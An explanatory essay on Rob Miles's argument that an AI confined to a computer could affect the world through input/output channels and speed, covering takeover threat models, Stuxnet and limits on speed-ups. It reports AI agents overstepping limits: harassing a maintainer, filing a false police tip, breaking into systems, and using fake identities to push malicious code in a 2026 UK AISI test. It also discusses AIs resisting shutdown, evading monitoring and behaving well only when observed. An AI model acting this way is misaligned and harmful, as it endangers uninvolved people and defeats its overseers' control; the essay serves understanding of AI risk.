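# Rob Miles on how an AI confined to a computer could affect the world

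## What does Miles argue in "What can AGI do? I/O and Speed"?

Rob Miles is a British science communicator who explains AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, to a general audience on YouTube. His 2017 video "What can AGI do? I/O and Speed" responds to people who think that an AI confined to a computer cannot be dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Miles argues that a program can do a great deal through ordinary input/output (I/O) channels, which are the routes by which information enters or leaves a computer, such as a screen, a file or an internet connection. He adds that it may also think much faster than people.

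The University of Cambridge's talk notice *Engineering Safe AI* describes Miles as known from Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and from his own channel. He also started AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk. A different Rob Miles, born in 1957, lectured in programming at the University of Hull.

### The objection that a program has no body

A program can only output symbols, such as characters on a screen, numbers in a file or signals down a cable. These move nothing until a person reads them and decides to act, or until somebody connects the cable to a machine that moves things. On this view, there is always a person between the computation and its effects, who can ignore the output or turn the computer off. Making the program cleverer doesn't help it, because its output is still only symbols on the same screen.

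Long experience with narrow AI, meaning programs that do only one kind of task, supports the objection. In conversation with Greenberg (2021) in *AI Safety and Solutions*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Miles gave the example of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any human. A person who plays against AlphaGo will lose, but only a game of Go. The program represents nothing beyond the Go board, and unplugging the computer is not a move in Go. The objection is right about programs like this because they cannot represent the possibility of being unplugged, so they cannot act to prevent it.

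Miles disagrees with this objection because of generality, which he defines as the range of problems and environments a system can act in. He treats it as a matter of degree. A system that reasons about the world at large can reason about its own off switch and the people who might press it, just as AlphaGo reasons about stones on a board. He told Greenberg that this generality is the core of the danger, and that greater capability then makes people more likely to lose. If he is right, the objection is true of narrow programs but may not hold for more general ones.

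That answer is incomplete, because a system could model its off switch in perfect detail and still have no way to affect it. What it could do depends on its outputs, which are the subject of the 2017 video.

### Input, output and speed

Miles's reply has two parts, I/O and speed, as the title suggests. On I/O, he argues that a computer's output can move money, start machines and give people instructions, often without anyone checking each one, whereas the objector pictures it as text that waits for a reader. Many people do their whole job this way from home, and their employers don't consider them powerless.

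*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Karnofsky imagines a huge and rapidly growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Their bodies are of no use to them here, but he thinks we should still worry about them, and so should also worry about a large set of disembodied AIs. The comparison counts against the claim that something without a body nearby is harmless. But it assumes that the people are numerous, skilled, hostile and online, and each of those assumptions needs its own defence when the subject is AI.

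Karnofsky distinguishes his argument from an older one, in which a "superintelligent" AI manipulates people and invents overpowering technology. He assumes the AIs have only human-level ability and relies on their numbers and resources. The argument from I/O and speed can also assume only human-level intelligence. The question is then what changes when a program exactly as intelligent as an ordinary person gets better connections to other software and faster hardware, but no more intelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible still has to deal with that question.

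In *The insanity of trying to make safe AGI*, a thread on a gaming forum, Christopher (2017), a viewer, recalled a further point about I/O, that if a perfect program for some task already exists, an AGI will most likely just run it. Christopher was replying to a suggestion that a limited AI might help humans to supervise a more powerful one, and said that the tasks worth giving to an AGI are those that a limited AI cannot learn.

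Miles argues that an AGI that plays Go like a beginner could start AlphaGo, give it the position and play the move it returns. It could do arithmetic as fast as a calculator in the same way. Its own weak skills would then matter little where good software already exists, and narrow programs that are harmless by themselves would become parts of a general system.

People can run programs too, and a beginner with AlphaGo on a laptop also plays superhuman Go, so the AGI's advantage has to come from how it connects to the tool. A person reads the screen, thinks, types and waits, while a program can pass data directly to another program thousands of times in the course of one piece of work. This makes little difference over a single game of Go, but it could make a large difference in work that involves many small calls to many tools. Christopher's version is also one viewer's paraphrase, and "perfect"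 is a strong word in it. Most software is merely good, and an AGI would have to judge when to rely on it.

The second part of the reply is speed. A program that does the same thinking as a person can finish it sooner on faster hardware. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts speed as part of general intelligence. It gives speed a tenth of the total score, divided among ten abilities that include reading, writing, basic arithmetic and moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. It compares AI with the average well-educated adult, whereas Miles is interested in a machine that far surpasses that adult. Testers may measure speed as latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, or as throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given time. Miles returned to speed in a December 2018 video on whether corporations are superintelligences and, by Christopher's account, distinguished latency from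 throughput there.

Speed alone doesn't answer the objection that an AI without a body can't affect the world, because a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still affects nothing if it has no output. Miles's reply therefore depends on the I/O half of his argument. Speed multiplies what a system can do through its channels, since a faster system can send more messages in an hour and can react before anyone notices that there is something to react to. An objector should therefore ask which channels a given system has and whether its operators could close them.

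### Ability without motive

If all of this is correct, an AGI could have large effects on the world from inside a computer. People would be in danger only if somebody built an AGI and its goals conflicted with ours.

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* explicitly limits itself to arguing that AIs could defeat humanity "if they so chose", and leaves whether they would to other arguments. It also sets aside the possibility of several powerful AIs that do not share human goals. These AIs might hold one another in check and leave humans more or less unharmed, or they might join forces. According to AISafety.info, researchers disagree about how likely each outcome is.

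Miles has consistently expected someone to build AGI. The description in Upcarta's *Robert Miles*, a directory entry for his YouTube channel, calls true AGI "only a matter of time". In 2021 he called advanced AI "pretty likely on the way, sooner or later", mostly because of incentives. General systems are more useful than narrow ones, so if everyone who cares about safety declined to pursue generality, people who care less would pursue it anyway. He thought the best course might be to go very slowly or not at all, but he also thought humanity was too badly coordinated to do that.

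Miles's case for a conflict of goals is longer and does not depend on I/O. One of his arguments, from the conversation with Greenberg, is about trade-offs. In his example, a company tells an AI to make a bank balance as high as possible. Money, time and matter are all limited, so past a certain point each further gain requires giving up something else, and the AI will give up anything that its goal leaves out. Adding exceptions does not solve the problem. If the designers protect the twenty things they care about most, the AI can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

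A second argument, called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Nearly everyone is pleased to receive money, whatever they plan to do with it. Miles argues that a system with almost any objective similarly does better if it stays switched on, nobody alters its objective, and it has more resources. It would then have a reason to resist its operators, even without malice towards them.

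Both arguments assume a system that pursues an objective hard and consistently. Miles acknowledged to Greenberg that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like the idealised maximiser in his examples, but he claims that the trouble grows as real systems come closer to the ideal. Much therefore depends on how close they come, and that depends on how developers train AI systems and what the training produces. Someone could accept everything in the 2017 video and still disagree with Miles on this point, because the video only addresses people who share his fears about an AI's goals but think that the lack of a body makes it harmless.

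### Miles's position in 2025

Eight years after the video, Miles set out his wider views in a long interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, in the Doom Debates episode *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. The two agree on most things, and Shapira spoke of "preaching to the choir", so the interview is more useful as a record of Miles's views than as a test of them.

Miles expects events to unfold almost entirely on computers. First, AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step, take over more and more of the work of AI research. Humans stay involved for a while, or believe they are supervising, but too much happens for them to follow. The agents then find designs that work better and use computing power more efficiently than large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Much of what developers have learned about making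 language models behave then no longer applies. Because so much computing power is already installed, the new systems can run fast and in large numbers from the start. After several generations, few people understand how the systems work, and nobody has more than weak assurances about their goals. Miles concludes that if very capable systems have a goal, they will probably achieve it.

The story keeps all the elements of the 2017 argument. No robot appears at any stage, and speed matters throughout. It adds a feedback loop, in which the first important thing AI does through its channels is improve AI. Miles said he found it hard to tell whether he thought the story was more likely than the alternatives or just more coherent.

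He also argued that intelligence well above the human level is possible, though the 2017 argument doesn't depend on this claim. He pointed out that humanity as a whole can do far more than any individual, so physical systems much more capable than a person already exist. A group of that size in which everyone had the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann would be more capable still. He finds an argument from evolution most compelling. Culture changes so much faster than biology that a technological civilization should appear almost as soon as a species is intelligent enough to sustain one, so humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence required.

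Shapira gave him the standard reply that a much smarter system might be possible but would gain little, because humans have already made the easy discoveries. Miles answered that this argument would have worked very well in the year 1200. His answer is fair against anyone who is sure that no easy discoveries remain, but it doesn't show how many are left. The evolutionary argument has a similar limit, since it places humans near the bottom of a scale without showing how long the scale is or what each further step is worth. Humanity as a whole is also an awkward example of what intelligence alone can do, because it includes several billion people who can act physically.

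Miles said in 2022 that AGI was about ten years away. Asked in 2025 whether that now meant seven, he said seven years was plausible but towards the high end, and that it would probably take less time, depending on the definition.

Miles doubts there will be a useful warning for people who would prefer not to worry about AI until one has done serious harm from inside a computer. He said present systems already do malicious things, but people find them funny. An act alarming enough to change minds would require strategic skill and a good understanding of how people respond, and a system with those abilities might already be capable of an irreversible catastrophe. The gap between being able to alarm people and being able to cause such a catastrophe could be very small, or might not exist.

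Miles regards any probability of disaster between 10% and 90% as defensible. Most of his uncertainty is about what people will do, since he thinks humanity would be fine if it made all the right choices. He would pause progress on general-purpose agents, above all those that can help with AI research, under an international treaty with real enforcement and a clear condition for starting again. He would like image generators and other narrow tools to keep improving, and says their harms are of the kind that new technology usually brings.

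## What can a program do in the world through ordinary input and output?

A program's output can affect the physical world through a bank that makes a payment, a person who follows an instruction, another program, or a machine that takes commands from a network. All four handle ordinary business every day. Miles's argument depends on how much an AI could do through them on its own initiative, and where people would stop it.

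### Money and people

Money is the most general of these routes, because anyone who has it can pay people to do physical work almost anywhere. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay that collects replies to the objection that an AI has no body, lists jobs that people already do entirely over the internet, such as writing, design, programming and customer service. A program that did the same work equally well could charge for it. It could also trade shares, as software at investment firms has long done without a person approving each order. Spending money is easier than earning it, since online shops and companies that rent out computing power rarely meet their customers.

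Holding the money is harder, because a program cannot legally own a bank account and banks check the identity of people who open one. It would need a person or company to hold the account, knowingly or not, or it would have to misuse someone else's. Cryptocurrency avoids the need for a bank, though many sellers don't accept it. In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AIs with the skills of engineers and traders might together build an economy that matched or exceeded ours. That forecast depends on enormous numbers of copies, so we can't infer from it how much a single system could earn before someone asked where the money was going.

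A program can also try to persuade, deceive or threaten people without paying them, and AI agents have already done this. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing graphs. When the maintainer, who decides which changes go in, rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model under test used a web form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic detected and reported it two months later.

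In both cases an agent reached people who could act physically, and in the second those people had guns and powers of arrest. But getting people to do what you want is much harder than reaching them, and neither case is evidence that agents are good at it.

### Software and machines

A program can also affect other programs directly, without persuading anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had put them on the open internet. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review because they contained signs of internet access. The review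 found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Such break-ins therefore look rare, at least in Anthropic's records. A break-in can move physical objects only if the computer controls a machine.

Many computers control physical machines. Factories and power stations run on industrial control systems, which open valves and set the speed of motors. The best-known attack on one is Stuxnet, malicious software that people wrote without AI and that probably reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009. It altered the speed of the motors that spin the plant's centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, while hiding its presence from the operators.

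Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak of 8,692. The trouble was concentrated in one section of the plant, where 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges (1,804 machines) were out of use by February 2010.

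The evidence linking Stuxnet to the centrifuge failures is circumstantial but fairly strong. The code contained a normal running frequency of 1,064 hertz, and officials who followed the Iranian programme gave 1,064 or 1,065 hertz for this type of centrifuge. Iran's president also admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. But this type broke often anyway, at rates of up to 10% a year, and Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet was written to find. Output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, although it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the same analysts believed by February 2011 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and had slowed the programme without stopping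 it.

If that is right, code alone can break heavy machinery that a computer controls. But Stuxnet needed people to do more than write it. Its makers seem to have known things about the plant's equipment that the international inspectors did not. The control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the code in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. Afterwards, Iranian staff replaced the broken machines and carried on.

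An AI may now be able to do some of the work that Stuxnet's makers did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A simulation is an easier target than a working plant, where engineers can shut equipment down by hand.

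### People on another planet, and dictators

These routes make Karnofsky's thought experiment persuasive. His skilled people on another planet could earn money here, hire helpers, break into computers and send commands to machines. The AI he has in mind can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, so its lack of a body leaves it in much the same position as those people.

One large difference is that the people on the other planet have their own food, electricity and computers, all out of our reach. An AI runs on computers on Earth, with human staff and electricity from a grid that humans operate. So the thought experiment removes not only the body but also our ability to shut the AI down, which the objector was relying on. Karnofsky grants that people could unplug the servers, and that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he still expects a large population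 of them to find some way to be safe from shutdown. That expectation doesn't follow from the thought experiment and needs its own support.

*Memetic Judo #2* has a shorter comparison, which it credits to the writer Karl von Wendt. If an AGI could not change the world much without a body, then neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade another country on his own. A dictator does act mainly through words, but they work because police, soldiers and officials carry them out, each expecting the others to punish a refusal. Once that expectation goes, the same words achieve nothing. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army turned against him in December 1989, and he lost power within days.

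A dictator can do without physical strength because he already commands an institution, but a newly built AI has no army or officials, and the comparison doesn't explain how it would get them. It might use someone else's authority, by impersonating a manager or reporting a false crime to the police. People might also give it authority, such as by letting it run a department and its budget. Dictators also start out without enforcers and win them over with promises, payments and threats, all of which can be sent as text. But most took years to do this and had allies who knew them in person.

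### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to win someone over in this way, without authority or instructions to do so. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In each run an agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

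In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried methods the rules allowed, which failed. It then decided it could reach its target through a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Bot Mutiny recounts from Anthropic's assessment that the agent submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human. An outside developer examined other code the agent had uploaded and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then used a second fake account to vouch for its change. A maintainer refused the code, and the agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

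UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, states more firmly that there was none. The agent used a connection that the testers had given it, so it had not broken out of anything. The mistaken instructions don't fully explain its conduct, because agents in some other runs went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

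The result gives Miles's argument mixed support. A program with an internet connection opened accounts, wrote to strangers and presented them with dangerous code, without anyone directing it. It failed at the step where a person had to agree. The institute judged that in several cases it failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant. Bot Mutiny also reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Commercial users would therefore have been better protected than the testers were.

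Both organisations then replayed the run with simulated tools to find out what would have stopped the agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 facts to the agent's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet connection was real. With about four of these facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. It still attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 facts. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

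In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of possible harm seems to have worked mainly before the agent had settled on its plan. By Bot Mutiny's account, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and only 5% of the time when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" may explain this.

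Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both later Anthropic models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model's reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated.

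Anthropic's improvement is also open to doubt, because its newer models more often recognised that they were being tested and might behave worse when they did not. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the models were careful only because they were being observed. Models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that these two models might attack more often where the obstacles are lower.

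### Dependence on human labour

Even if future agents get better at all of this, people would still run the power stations, make the computer chips and replace the parts that wear out. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises this objection in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*. *Memetic Judo #2* gives a short version, that an AI would probably not turn against us while it depends on us for its servers and electricity. The objection is a good one even if everything above about money, persuasion and software is true, because an AI that is very good at deceiving people might still be unable to repair an electrical transformer.

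Part of the objection is that an AI has a motive not to harm the people who keep it running, because it would be harming itself. That would deter a system that plans far ahead and cares about continuing to run, but not one that simply pushes on with the task in front of it, which is how UK AISI explains what Mythos 5 did. Depending on people also doesn't prevent an AI from doing damage that falls short of a takeover. Stuxnet probably wrecked Iranian centrifuges even though it ran on computers that Iranian staff powered and maintained.

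The rest of the objection is that people could refuse to work for a hostile AI, but to do so they would have to know they were working for one. Power station workers, for example, don't know which computations their electricity runs. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would give the authorities little reason to look. Some allies might be sympathisers and others victims of blackmail. *Memetic Judo #2* adds remote workers and contractors who don't know who is employing them. These seem the most plausible, because nobody has to ask them to do anything strange.

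This reply is fairly strong, since it explains how an AI could keep running among people who would object if they knew. But an AI in that position needs the economy to keep working, so it has to leave most people alive and at their jobs. It also needs to stay hidden, which gets harder the more it does. The agents' activity in the July test began on 25 July, and an alarm about unusual network traffic exposed it three days later.

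Karnofsky also imagines AIs that appear to be working for a company while using its servers for their own purposes. They would need no outside helpers, but they would have to fool the company's monitoring for as long as the plan took. He adds that governments might hesitate to attack a group of AIs with enough destructive power, as they now hesitate to attack some small countries. That could protect AIs that still depended on human labour. Each side would then be able to ruin the other, which would be dangerous for people but well short of the outright defeat Karnofsky has in mind.

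Robots are the only one of these replies that would end AIs' dependence on people. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots, vehicles and weapons because they benefit from it, so a hostile AI might not have to build any itself. But for AIs to manage without us, robots would have to do all the essential work behind a data centre, including mining, chip-making and repairing other robots. A power station that robots run almost entirely would still stop if nobody could do the one repair the robots can't. The objection therefore holds as long as people do some essential part of this work, and how long that lasts depends largely on what they choose to automate.

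## How much difference does thinking faster make?

### Neurons and chips

Arguments that machines could think very fast usually start with hardware. A neuron, the brain's basic signalling cell, fires at most a few hundred times a second. A switch on a computer chip can change state billions of times a second, roughly ten million times faster. If a whole mind ran faster by the same ratio, it would do a year of thinking in about three seconds.

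That doesn't follow, because the ratio compares single parts, and one thought takes a great many operations. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time, and a chip has to do the equivalent work as arithmetic. In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that running a human-level AI takes about 100 trillion operations a second. A processor that did two billion operations a second, one at a time, would then need about 14 hours for one second of human thought, making it 50,000 times slower than a person despite its much faster parts.

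Chips built for AI do many operations at once, and the fastest do more than 10^15 a second. On Karnofsky's assumption, one such chip could think at least ten times as fast as a person if all its operations went into a single line of thought. That is hard to arrange because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can speed up the arithmetic within a step, but they can't start a later step before the earlier ones finish. We have to time a system on real tasks to find its speed-up, meaning how many times faster than a person it does the same thinking.

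At 1,000 times human speed, an AI would do about 2.7 years of human thinking in a day, and waiting an hour for someone to answer an email would be like waiting six weeks. At a million times, a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds. A system thinking 1,000 times faster than a person would have had the equivalent of eight years to plan in the three days before an alarm exposed the agents in UK AISI's July test.

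### How fast models work now

Measured speed-ups on ordinary work are far smaller. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans, though this varies with the model, the task and the setup.

METR is better known for its "time horizon", which measures how difficult a task a model can manage. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed about half the time. People often mistake it for a measure of speed or stamina, but a model with an eight-hour horizon might take only twenty minutes to finish a task that takes an expert eight hours.

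The trade news site PPC Land reports a similar speed from a study that compared agents with human workers. The agents were 88% faster, or about eight times as fast if that means they took 88% less time. Some data analysis and administrative jobs that took people hours took the agents under ten minutes. But the agents' work was of significantly lower quality, so they were not really doing the same thinking faster.

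Speed-ups look larger if we measure only how fast a model writes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, timed one model at about 91 tokens a second, or about 4,000 words a minute, which is more than 25 times as fast as a person talks. But the same model produced about 139,000 tokens for each task, roughly as much text as a novel, which took about 25 minutes. A person would do most of these tasks with far fewer words, so much of the model's advantage in writing speed is lost by the time it finishes the task.

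Mathematical research may be an exception. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes, a little sourly, a new way of working in which a mathematician pastes an open problem into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, adds some encouragement and waits "an hour or two". If a person would have needed three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, the AI is several hundred times faster. However, the problem was open, so nobody knows how long a person would have needed. The right person might have solved it in a week, or nobody might have solved it at all.

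### Many copies

All these figures are about latency. A company can increase throughput enormously without changing latency by running many copies of a model side by side.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a broad set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. Each result used on average "3 hours" of ChatGPT Pro computing, which is an amount of computing and may differ from the elapsed time. If every attempt had taken three hours and the model had worked through them one at a time, all 4,000 or so would have taken about 16 months. Enough copies working at once could have finished in an afternoon, but no single proof would have arrived sooner.

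The individual proofs seem to have needed little teamwork. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and his colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost OpenAI $400,000 to $4 million, which is very little for a company of its size.

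In 2022, Karnofsky estimated that a company that trained an AI to match a person at every kind of intellectual work could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. The number is so large because developing a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

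The estimate is for hardware that Karnofsky expected to exist around 2036, and it is very sensitive to two inputs he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His figure for the computing needed to run each copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and using her figure would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. His training figure is ten times her central estimate of the computing available in 2036. If a developer reached human level with a training run of 10^27 operations, and each copy still needed the same computing to run, the same division would give only about 300,000 copies. So a company that finds a way to train such a system with less computing will start with fewer copies, unless it has other computers to run them on.

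The number of copies would probably grow after that. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If that applied to the computing power needed to run them, the same hardware could hold 27 times as many copies after three years. Even 300,000 tireless experts would be a large workforce, but how much they could achieve depends on whether anyone can divide the work among them.

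### The parts of a job that don't speed up

The most serious objection to the argument from speed is that thinking is only part of most jobs. A chemist also waits for reactions to finish, a builder for concrete to set and a lawyer for the court. These waits are bottlenecks, which limit the pace of the whole process however quickly the other work is done.

Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a job, and that a system does the thinking s times faster. If the job used to take one unit of time, the rest of it still takes 1 − p, and the thinking now takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

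1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. The table gives the speed-up of the whole job for different values.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a ten-hour job is thinking, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human cuts those five hours to 18 seconds. The other five hours remain, so the job goes only about twice as fast. Making the system another thousand times faster saves less than 18 seconds more. In jobs like this, shortening the remaining steps would be much more useful.

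The limit already matters for agents that work entirely on computers. The model that Artificial Analysis timed spent about 12% of its time waiting for software tools to run. Even if its thinking took no time at all, it would finish its tasks only about eight times as fast, unless the tools got faster too.

The same formula limits what extra copies can do, with p as the share of the work that copies can do at the same time and s as the number of copies. If a tenth of a project has to happen in order, with each step depending on the one before, 1,000 copies finish it about ten times sooner than one copy, and 300 million copies are hardly any faster. Copies are most useful when the tasks are already separate, as OpenAI's 4,000 problems were.

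People are often the slowest step. In his 2025 interview with Shapira, Miles said that keeping a human in the loop limits the pace. A later PPC Land article describes a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study of AI agents and human workers, which involved 48 workers and 16 tasks. When people handed whole tasks to AI, their work could become 17.7% slower, including the time spent checking the results. People who used AI as an aid within their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient.

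METR (2026) found a related problem when it tried to estimate time savings from records of its own staff using coding agents. The records leave out everything the staff did without AI, so savings on the recorded tasks overstate the gain across all their work. The estimate also covered only seven people in one month.

A person who approves each step slows the system but also has a chance to stop it. Operators can speed the system up by dropping these checks, and competition gives them a reason to. An AI acting against its operators' wishes would not wait for approval anyway, as the July test showed, but it would still have to wait for replies from anyone it was trying to persuade.

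Defenders of the argument from speed reply that better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. The formula treats the rest of the job as fixed, but a good scientist learns more from each experiment and skips those with predictable results. Suppose a project is half thinking and half experiments, and a system thinks 1,000 times faster than a person. It could do a hundred times as much thinking as a person would about which experiments to run, and still finish that thinking in a tenth of the time. If it could then skip four out of five experiments, the project would go nearly seven times as fast, compared with about twice as fast if it ran them all.

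This is a good reply, and it shows that the figures in the table are not an upper limit. But the reply applies only where thought can replace observation. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, somebody has to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result, which also takes data. A system could also run more experiments at the same time, but for now that requires laboratories and people to work in them.

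How much speed adds to the danger depends on the activity. Looking for weaknesses in a copied program involves almost no waiting, so a fast system could do in minutes what takes a person weeks. Winning a stranger's trust by email takes as long as the stranger takes to answer, and building a factory takes longer. AI research, which Miles expects agents to take over first, falls in between. Most of it happens on computers, but training a large model can take months on thousands of chips.

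### Mathematics and the economy

If bottlenecks matter this much, AI should have had its largest effects on jobs that are almost all thinking, and much smaller effects elsewhere. The evidence from 2026 fits that prediction well.

Mathematics is as close to pure thinking as any profession gets. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

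The gains are hard to find in the economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, thinks that AI has begun to raise American productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also estimates that building and equipping data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures measure the effect of more spending and deliberately exclude any productivity gains from AI.

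American productivity growth, measured as output per hour, rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. CSIS considers the data too thin to tell whether AI is responsible. Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise began before today's AI tools spread.

The formula can show why a large speed-up in some work may barely raise total output. If AI did 2% of all the work in an economy eight times faster, and people used the time saved equally well, output would rise by less than 2%. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Dean Baker similarly argues that an economy-wide boom needs gains almost everywhere, including in hospitals, restaurants and hair salons, or massive gains in the few industries where AI does help. He adds that new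 technology also creates work, as computers did when they made virus detection necessary.

But the contrast has several other possible explanations. The simplest is that most businesses have barely started using AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), another think tank, found the highest adoption in information, finance and professional services, and the lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Businesses also couldn't have used the system behind October's proofs, because it was an internal OpenAI model.

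Firms may also need to reorganise before they benefit. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) compared AI with electricity. Older factories arranged their machines around one central engine, which drove them through belts. Electric motors allowed a different layout, but the largest gains came only after firms learned to reorganise production around the motors. If AI follows the same course, we can learn little about its eventual effect from the present figures.

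Some gains may not show up in the statistics yet. Fortune (2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 executives, who reported larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The bank suggested that the extra output was still to come, but the executives might also have been too optimistic.

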